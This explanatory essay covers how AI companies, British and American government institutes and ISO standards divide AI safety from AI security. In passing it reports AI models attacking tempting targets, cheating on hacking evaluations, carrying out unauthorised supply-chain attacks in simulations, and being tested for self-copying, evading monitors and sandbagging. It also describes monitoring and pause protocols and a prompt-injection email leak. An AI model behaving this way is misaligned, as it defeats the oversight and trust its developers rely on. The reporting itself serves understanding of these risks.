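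Security methods fit the biased medical model badly because there is no adversary for a threat model to describe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats mistakes of this general kind as a job for standard safety engineering, such as testing, and expects those methods to work about as well on an AI system's mistakes as on people's. A company that ran all its safety work through a security department could end up with a model that is well protected from attackers but still misreads X-rays.

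The remaining option is to treat AI safety and AI security as overlapping fields. Qi and colleagues, Lin, Sun and Shroff, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues all prefer some version of it. So does Cisco (2025), which criticizes researchers, policymakers and practitioners for defining the terms inconsistently. Cisco proposes its own definition, which adds accountability to the usual list of things AI security should ensure.

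Treating safety and security as two overlapping fields accommodates every row of the table, but leaves unclear who should deal with a jailbreak or a meddling employee. Zhao proposes keeping the concepts separate and organising the exchange between them. He wants Chinese engineers to stop using *anquan* for both and to call security *anbao*, a word already used for guarding people and buildings. He also cites a framework by Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly in which safety and security specialists work fairly independently and exchange information at set points. In his example of the car update, the security team would report at one of those points that an attacker could get round the signature check, and the safety team would have to reopen its argument.

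Hong and colleagues doubt that every requirement needs to be labeled as safety or security. Their example is a business rule that refunds above $50 require approval. An agent might break the rule because a fraudster tricked it or because it made a mistake. Whether this is a safety rule or a security rule depends on which case the engineer has in mind, and a reader can't tell that from the wording. They conclude that forcing each rule into one category obscures more than it clarifies. They are surely right about the refund rule, because the same check stops both the fraudster and the mistake. It is harder to treat the novelist and the man who rewords his request 5,000 times alike, since a filter that is good enough for her may be useless against him.

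## Which team owns which risk inside AI companies

Even without settled definitions of safety and security, a company has to decide who responds when someone steals a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or gets past its filters. Large AI developers usually divide the work among four groups. Security staff protect networks and model weights and control what employees can access. Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its makers want. Capability testers assess how much a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Usage-policy staff, often called safeguards or trust and safety, watch for rule-breaking and close the accounts of customers responsible.

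In 2023, OpenAI made a Preparedness team responsible for evaluating and forecasting severe risks, and had it draw on separate teams for Safety Systems, Security, Policy Research and Superalignment, then its alignment group. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, commits the company to publish goals under four headings: Security, Alignment, Safeguards and Policy. These headings describe areas of work, which may or may not have their own departments.

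Unlike the other teams, capability testers don't run any defences, but their results determine how much those teams have to do. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the hire would work in Safety Systems, develop threat models, set risk thresholds and decide when a model needed more safeguards or restrictions.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and reassigned its subjects to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people lead different subjects. Constantin's original article concluded that no single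 team now had a view of all the risks, but if OpenAI's description is right, at least one manager, Jain, does.

Security's place is less clear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document explaining how the company meets its legal duties, lists the chief information security officer separately from the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness. That suggests separate reporting lines, but a list of titles doesn't show who reports to whom.

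### What each company requires before release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, sets separate requirements for protecting a model from theft, stopping customers from misusing it, and containing it if it misbehaves. The requirements depend on which dangerous capability testers find. In biology, for example, a model counts as "High" if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The table shows what a High rating triggers.

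| Capability rated High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Yes, before outside release | No |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes, for outside release | Yes, for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | No | No |

All three ratings trigger security controls, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters. The self-improvement rating triggers only these controls. A model that speeds up AI research is valuable to steal, but OpenAI's concern isn't customers who ask it for help with experiments.

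The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that only cybersecurity triggers the framework's safeguards against misalignment. The framework's stated reason is that a model that can break through sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. The framework also proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any High-rated model that can carry out long tasks without direction.

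The 2025 framework set no standards for the "Critical" rating, which is above High, and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified some. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused some work, wrote stricter rules for isolating models from the internet, and let each piece of work resume once it met them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had therefore written the standard and judged its own compliance within about a month. No outside body had a standard ready to use, so the safeguards deserve more scrutiny.

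Anthropic has moved towards a joint requirement. Its earlier policy set separate security and deployment standards for more dangerous models. In the plans on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the deployment standard covered filters that screen requests and answers, and the security standard included approval by several people before anyone could access the model weights. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights to catch intruders. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the policy's first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before the next level.

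The 2026 policy instead recommends that a developer make one strong argument covering both harm done through the product and harm done with stolen weights. For a model that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should show that neither route would make users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

A made-up example shows why one argument covering both risks is better than two separate ones. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of getting past the filters and an independent 5% chance of stealing the weights. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.99 × 0.95), or about 6%. If the safeguards team cuts the chance of getting past the filters to 0.1%, the total falls only to about 5.1%. The team has met an ambitious target, but the company would have reduced its risk more by spending the money on security.

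The joint argument comes with a weaker promise, though, because Anthropic presents it as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. For this first threshold, Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation and promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts, the recommendation is higher, at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of use.

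Some security controls can also protect against misalignment. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) puts model-weight security in the chapter on misalignment, among the measures that can block a harmful action. Controls that stop thieves from copying the weights out can also stop a model from doing so. The security team may therefore maintain controls that the alignment team's argument depends on.

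Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) also separates security measures against theft of model weights from deployment measures against misuse. It ties both to "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. That version extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

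At OpenAI and Anthropic, the work of the separate teams comes together again when someone has to approve a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards, and senior management accepts or rejects them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, make the final decision on each risk report and the resulting plans. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

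### How the division affects a decision

Teams that report to different managers can also bring different kinds of evidence to the approval meeting. OpenAI's security staff can cite penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in, and outside audits of their controls. The people assessing a model's behaviour have evaluations, which are less conclusive. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

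The Astra figures illustrate the difference in metrics. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The average improved greatly, but a security engineer will want to know how the next layer of defence handles the other 8.5%. OpenAI has further layers, including classifiers and account monitoring, so the refusal rate alone doesn't show how often an attack succeeds.

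To test for misaligned actions, OpenAI used a different method: it gave models very hard hacking exercises and placed tempting targets in the surrounding system, to see whether they would attack those instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulated environment that OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face break-in. It can't replace a check on whether the real network would contain a model that did try.

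OpenAI has started asking for evidence in a form that could bring these results together. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a written argument with evidence for each step, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI.

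Outside reports of security and safety problems also take different routes. OpenAI runs vulnerability disclosure programmes for people who find security flaws in its systems. Users who see a model do something dangerous can send a support ticket or fill in a form, and the company also learns of safety incidents through its own monitoring, employees, regulators and the press. It has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents.

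Suppose a researcher uses prompt injection to make an agent forward a customer's email. The leak falls under the security plan, but the model's tendency to follow planted instructions is a behavioural fault. OpenAI's published framework has no rule for which plan leads in such a case, though the company may well have an internal one. Without such a rule, the security team could stop the leak and close the case before anyone responsible for training had looked at the model.

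Anthropic uses a practice from security, the bounty, to test its safeguards by paying outsiders who find serious jailbreaks. It also set a goal of building an internal method that could match or exceed the combined efforts of its bounty participants. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had met this goal, at least against the filters for biological weapons.

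### Secrecy

Security teams limit what each employee knows and can access, so that one stolen password or disloyal colleague does less damage. Anthropic's plans included research tools that give no direct access to the model weights, and several levels of clearance. But people who assess a model's safety often need to see how it was trained, and outsiders can't check a company's reasoning if the company withholds crucial parts of it.

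Under its policy, Anthropic promises to show complete risk reports to at least 200 employees and minimally redacted versions to all staff with regular clearance. The public gets a more heavily redacted version. If the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions are significant, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete copy and publish an assessment that includes a judgement on the redactions.

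At OpenAI, the same tension contributed to a public dispute in October 2026, after the company fired three safety researchers. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that close contact with outside evaluators was part of their work. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and they write that internal policies for it "were being developed in real time". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

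The public accounts don't establish who was right, but they show that a researcher can see a conversation as necessary safety work while the people who protect the company's information see it as a breach of policy. The three asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. In November, OpenAI published protocols for embedded assessments by four such organizations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, disputes and publication.

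### Specialists and handovers

Companies have good reasons to keep specialist safety and security teams. Someone who can secure a cloud network may not know how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, and few alignment researchers could investigate a break-in. Separate teams can also give independent opinions. If the people who test a model report to the manager who has promised to launch it, they may find it harder to recommend a delay. A company that limits access to its model weights also has to keep most of its staff, including most of its safety staff, away from them.

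Dividing risks between teams causes trouble when a problem crosses from one team's area into another's. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It didn't monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. The company has described this gap in coverage but hasn't said that a failed handover caused it, so its account doesn't establish that the break-in resulted from how its teams were organized. Its remedy does change how the teams work together, however.

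Under OpenAI's new arrangement, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

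This procedure spares the teams an argument about whether the event is a safety or security problem, because they should stop the model either way. It also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. An hour or so may pass between the first concern and the pause, and a capable agent could do a lot of damage in that time.

Anthropic plans something similar for its records. As part of preparing for AI that can automate research, it wants to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that departs from the company's published principles. A shared log could reveal a pattern that no team would recognise from its own records. But it would also give anyone who can read it an unusually complete view of the company, and security teams try to restrict that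 kind of access.

### Board committees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees management's decisions under the Preparedness Framework. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge companies by behaviour they can verify.

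The committee's power depends on what "oversees" means. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), says the committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, makes the final decision on new models. OpenAI's framework gives that decision to management. Both can be true if the committee can overrule a release that management has approved. The report translates "safety" in the committee's name as *anquan* and "security" as *anbao*, the pair of words Zhao recommends.

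Other bodies cover only safety or only security. Anthropic's 2024 plans included an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes, and in December 2025 OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council that would bring in experienced cyber defenders (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust see both safety and security through the company's risk reports, which cover security, deployment safeguards and alignment.

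The most consequential decisions also tend to involve both safety and security. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep pace with development.

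### Companies that only use AI

A bank or hospital that buys an AI system has no model weights to protect and usually no alignment researchers. It has a security chief, lawyers, privacy staff and the managers who wanted the system, and it must decide which of them is responsible for the system's mistakes.

There is little survey evidence on that choice. For *The State of AI* (2025), McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024. Among those whose organizations used AI, 28% said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17% named the board. On average, respondents named two leaders. Respondents were describing their own employers, and overseeing governance is broader than owning a particular risk. A chief executive may be formally responsible while a security analyst and a product manager each assume the other has checked the chatbot.

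The work is likely to divide along the lines of existing jobs, though this is an inference. A security chief can ask where the supplier stores customer data and who can log in. Privacy staff can ask whether the company may lawfully use that data. Neither question would reveal that a hiring tool is biased, and the manager who bought the tool to save time has little reason to check for bias.

Suppliers now also pass some decisions to their customers. When OpenAI's monitor flags an action by Astra as possibly unauthorised, it can pause the task until the user reviews the action. If the customer has connected to the model through its own software, the task stops instead. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. After several false alarms, an accountant trying to finish a spreadsheet may approve the next action without reading it, unless the employer has decided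 who should review it first.

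## Government institutes and the change from "safety" to "security"

Governments that test AI models have had to sort risks much as companies do, and two have renamed their institutes. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The United States removed "safety" from its institute's name that June. British ministers said the new name reflected what their institute already did, while critics feared that it would stop studying unintended harms. The British institute's publications since then suggest that it stopped studying bias but kept most of its other research topics.

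### The first fifteen months

The British institute began with a wide remit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would examine risks ranging "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early tests: capabilities that could help malicious people, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Biased outputs and discrimination came under effects on society. The paper also put AI security in the institute's scope from the start, alongside AI safety.

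The AI Safety Institute (2024) soon published a bias test of its own. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to act as a friend and recommend careers. The researchers tested career advice because it could affect a person's later earnings. If a teenager who liked French and history came from an affluent family, the model recommended diplomacy in 93% of its answers and work as a historian in only 4%. Once the researchers made the parents less affluent, diplomacy fell to 13% and work as a historian rose to 74%.

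Even then, the institute said its next studies of society would concentrate on psychological effects and on what AI leads people to believe. In November 2024, *Our First Year*, by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, listed the subjects of its tests as cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and impacts on society. It didn't mention bias, which may have been becoming a lower priority before any minister ruled it out.

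### What the minister put in and left out

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who has chaired the institute since it began, said it had always focused on security. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 launch announcement, though it better describes what the institute was testing by late 2024.

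Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The 2023 plans already covered the weapons and cyberattacks. The main addition was a criminal-misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released the weights.

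He ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. Of the two, only bias had been one of the four areas for early tests.

Risks from the models themselves remained part of the institute's work. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from AI systems acting without human direction, as well as from people misusing them. The Munich announcement did not mention the first of these dangers, and anyone who read only that could reasonably conclude that the institute now dealt only with criminals and hostile states.

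### Two jobs called security

The new name also conflated two meanings of "security". One is the security of an AI system, which a thief breaches by copying a model's weights. The other is national security, which a terrorist threatens by planning a chemical attack with a chatbot's help, even if he doesn't break into any system. Nearly everything on Kyle's list is a threat to national security.

In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has the main responsibility for protecting AI systems from attack. Kyle describes it as the national technical authority for cyber security, including for AI. Shortly before the renaming, DSIT also published a code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which a minister told the UK Parliament would contribute to a global standard. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched with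 universities and industry in November 2024, works on both kinds of security.

The institute mostly studies threats to the country, but it also tests how well AI systems withstand attack. Its staff try to jailbreak models before release and study data poisoning and prompt injection, working closely with the NCSC. A developer worried about spies in its network would probably call the NCSC. If it wanted to know whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent, it would call the institute, and it could reasonably call either about prompt injection.

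### How far the work changed

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published on the day of the announcement. It compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. It also warned about models that malfunction while helping to run water systems, electricity grids or financial markets.

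This was a fair reading of the announcement but mostly wrong as a prediction. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, listed six areas of risk. Three concerned misuse: cyberattacks, science with both good and harmful uses, and crime. The other three were autonomous systems, human influence and the resilience of society.

Almost anyone would call the institute's work on autonomous systems AI safety research. The institute had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model had to smuggle out model weights while completing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it. The institute also planned tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation so that its developers underestimate it. The institute borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to map these risks.

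The table compares the institute's published work and plans under its two names.

| Subject | As the AI Safety Institute | As the AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Tested from the start | Still tested |
| Other crime | No dedicated team | A criminal-misuse team with the Home Office |
| Bias | In the founding remit, with published tests in 2024 | Ruled out |
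| Effects on people and society | Persuasion, psychological effects, patterns of use | Manipulation, emotional bonds with chatbots, overreliance, effects on jobs |
| Loss of control | Tests of agents, and demonstrations with outside researchers | Tests of self-copying and sandbagging, and later separate work on alignment and control |
| Attacks on AI models | Tests of safeguards | Tests of safeguards, with research on poisoning and prompt injection |

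The most publicised additions look modest in the agenda, although a list of subjects is weak evidence of how many people work on each, and the institute keeps some of its methods and aims secret. Kyle had put child sexual abuse near the top of his announcement, but in May the institute called it an emerging area that it was exploring. In its early tests of criminal misuse, the institute asked models questions such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. Another model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that these tests covered only single questions in text, and measured whether a model complied, which is easier to establish than whether its answer would help a criminal.

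The AI Security Institute's later work focused more on the models themselves, and by mid-2026 its listed research areas included alignment and control. Its budget was then £66 million a year. Its leaders had backgrounds in both security and AI research. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, while the chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

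In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, tampering with software that others depend on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra had never attacked the tempting targets placed around its task. The tests differed, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but a government that relied only on OpenAI's figures would have had a more favourable view of the model.

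The Center for AI Policy's concern about malfunctions is still partly valid for those that don't involve a model scheming or escaping. The institute's work on societal resilience covers unreliable outputs and AI built into critical infrastructure, but in this area it mainly plans to gather evidence and advise policymakers. It didn't propose testing whether a particular model is reliable enough to help run a waterworks.

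### The dispute over bias

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected most strongly to the removal of bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted Michael Birtwhistle, the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director, who was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias. He noted that the government had earlier promised to address such harms through the AI Safety Institute, and that the International AI Safety Report describes bias and discrimination as well-established harms of AI. He said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan to address them.

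Kyle answered that his department was handling bias elsewhere. It ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported work on reducing discrimination by AI, and a programme on AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that systems do what their suppliers claim. He also said that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. Birtwhistle said it did not, but neither of them cited a survey.

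DSIT made a better argument for the government's position in the institute's founding paper in 2023. It wrote that only governments can run tests related to national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. University researchers can repeat the career-advice test on any model that is open to the public, but they can't easily find out whether a model's advice on nerve agents is correct. If the institute has to choose, it makes sense for it to run the tests that others can't.

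But the institute also has access to some models before their release, which a university lacks. A researcher who finds in June that a model steers poorer teenagers away from diplomacy may be too late to help those who used it in May. Because bias is outside the institute's remit, the government's best-placed testers no longer look for it before release, when a developer could most easily fix it.

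Kyle's assurance also depended on a department that the government broke up in July 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, while online safety and disinformation went to the culture department. The announcement didn't say who would take over the work on bias.

### "Safety revisionism"

AI Now, an American research institute critical of the AI industry, had a different objection. Its chief AI scientist, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, saw the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of advanced AI. Khlaaf (2025) warned that advanced AI models have weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and that an adversary could extract sensitive training data. Superficial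 tests carried out in the name of security might lead to the models being cleared for use too early. She wanted evaluations insulated from partnerships with industry.

Her objection depends on two meanings of "security". A government that adopts an insecure model to defend the country may make the country easier to attack. The government described the defence partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess the risks of advanced AI, and Kyle's letter doesn't mention military deployment. Her point about independence is harder to dismiss, because the announcement of the new name also included a deal with Anthropic to look for uses of AI in public services.

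In April 2025, Khlaaf and West extended the criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies and some AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism": keeping safety engineering terms such as "safety", "safety cases" and "red-teaming" while replacing the field's methods with weaker ones. They mainly criticize the US military's use of AI.

Khlaaf and West base their argument on risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone has to act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the field of risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they normally accept in daily life, with an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should calculate the risk and the public's representatives should decide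 how much is acceptable. Khlaaf and West say that no legitimate body has made that decision for AI. They say that in the absence of such a decision, technologists have used an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify faster adoption with lower standards.

Their account fits people who say democracies must adopt military AI quickly to stay ahead. It fits less well with AI safety researchers who cite existential risk as a reason to slow down or stop. But the missing threshold is a real problem. The British institute says it never endorses a model as safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. By Starr's standard, this is proper modesty as long as somebody accountable to the public sets the limit. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 28 international partners agreed that models should not have certain dangerous capabilities without suitable safeguards, but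 according to Ilott and Leung, they still had to work out the specific thresholds.

### The American institute and the international network

The US government set up its AI Safety Institute within the standards agency NIST after a presidential order on AI, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reported in 2023. The Trump administration was less committed to the word "safety". In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that governments should put growth ahead of AI safety regulation, and both the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. The Center for AI Policy thought the US could safely follow Britain in changing "safety" to "security" in its institute's name if the institute kept studying both misuse and faults in the systems themselves.

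In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, chose the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which contains neither "safety" nor "security". Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but the remit he gave the centre is largely about national security. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for back doors and other hidden malicious behaviour, and helps to write guidance on securing AI systems. Its work therefore covers both meanings of security, protecting the country from threats involving AI and protecting AI systems from attack. It is also supposed to resist foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome, which is not normally part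 of either safety or security engineering.

Before the American change, Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, doubted that the new labels would matter much. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, he called earlier policy "largely ineffective anyway". He also worried that politicians would come to treat AI safety as a question of censorship.

The institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name. It first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Not every member has dropped the word. Australia has an AI Safety Institute, and the AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with it in May 2026.

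### Loss of control as a matter of national defence

By autumn 2026 the British government was treating runaway AI agents as a national security problem. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) proposed exploring whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect services such as hospitals and utilities, could help guard against AI systems that evade human oversight. The NCSC and the institute were also jointly working out how the country should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. The division of labour between protecting systems and studying dangerous models would be of little use in such an incident, because responders would need to know both how the agent got in and why it tried to get in.

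A law to protect hospitals would not necessarily let the institute inspect a model before release. In 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. Two years later, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) noted that the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models and relied on the companies' goodwill.

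That goodwill lapsed in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The institute's name probably had little to do with this, but a government that regards testing AI models as security work has more reason to keep the models and the results to itself, as with nuclear security. Testing software is easier to share. The institute gives away its own, Inspect, and evaluators in several countries, including the United States, already use it.

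## What ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and related standards each cover

The British institute never endorses a model as safe, so a company that wants something to show its customers can instead adopt a published standard and, for some standards, pay an auditor to certify that it complies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish three standards directly relevant to AI safety and security. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, ISO/IEC 42001 covers managing AI, and ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026, covers attacks on AI systems. A company can use all three and still have nobody clearly responsible for an AI agent that a stranger can trick into giving away money.

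### What a certificate proves

ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 are management-system standards. An auditor who certifies a company against either one confirms that the company manages a kind of risk in an orderly way, not that its products are safe or secure. For a lift manufacturer, the auditor would check that the company decides how much risk to accept, keeps an inspection schedule and acts on what the inspectors find. The auditor would read the inspection records but not test the brakes. Bodies that certify products follow a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065.

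Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, describes the audit process from the point of view of an auditor at Schellman, a firm that sells such audits. In the first stage, which takes a day or two, the auditor reads the company's policies and other documents to judge whether the company is ready. In the second, which takes one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and gathers evidence that they do what the documents describe. The certificate lasts three years, and in the second and third the auditor returns for a shorter check that covers only a sample of the detailed controls. ISO 27001 follows the same cycle, so a company can combine the two audits.

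Some certificates deserve less trust than others. An accredited auditor is one whose methods an accreditation body has reviewed and whose work it has observed during an audit. Sigman advises companies to use only accredited auditors. He recalls one organization that claimed to be the first to hold an ISO 42001 certificate before the standard's final draft had come out.

Even for an accredited certificate, the company decides what the auditor will examine. A shoe retailer could certify the department that runs its customer database and leave out its chatbot, so a customer needs to read the scope statement as well as the certificate. The company also decides how much risk is acceptable. Neither standard sets a maximum error rate or a maximum number of successful attacks. Starr wanted the public's representatives to set such limits, but these standards leave them to the company's managers.

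### ISO/IEC 27001: protecting information

ISO 27001 is meant to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. It dates from 2005, and its current edition from 2022. India has adopted the 2022 edition unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection — Information Security Management Systems — Requirements* (2023).

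A company that follows ISO 27001 starts by writing down its criteria for accepting a risk. It then looks for ways the information in scope could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and identifies a risk owner for each risk. It estimates how bad the consequences would be and how likely they are, ranks the risks and chooses controls to deal with them. Next, it compares its choice with the 93 controls in the standard's Annex A, which range from background checks on staff to the security of cables. It may leave some out, but must justify each omission in a document called the Statement of Applicability. Finally, the risk owners must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

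ISO 27001 focuses on what needs protecting, whether or not an adversary is involved. Its controls include protection against natural disasters, power failures and "intentional or unintentional physical threats".

ISO 27001 is much less useful for addressing harm that a system causes while its information stays intact. A medical model can misread scans from one group of patients while every record remains secret, unaltered and available. The standard requires a company to assess "potential consequences" only for risks to information, and it doesn't specify consequences for whom. A conscientious hospital would include harm to patients, but another might count only its legal costs.

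ISO 27001 also doesn't mention AI. It still applies to the computers that an AI system runs on and the data it uses, but someone has to include the system in the company's scope. BSI's *ISO/IEC 27001 certified?* warns companies that this doesn't happen automatically. BSI, the British standards body, sells certification to ISO 42001 and has an interest in pointing out gaps in the older standard, but the text of ISO 27001 supports this warning.

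### ISO/IEC 42001: managing AI

ISO and IEC published ISO 42001 in December 2023, and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Any organization that develops, provides or uses AI can apply it. It has the same clause structure as ISO 27001, so a company certified to one standard will find most of the other familiar.

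ISO 42001 and ISO 27001 differ in what a company has to assess. Under ISO 42001, a company analysing an AI risk must consider the consequences for "the organization, individuals and societies". It must also estimate the likelihood, but only "where applicable", a qualification that ISO 27001 doesn't include. The looser wording is understandable, since a company with a new model may have no record of failures to estimate a probability from.

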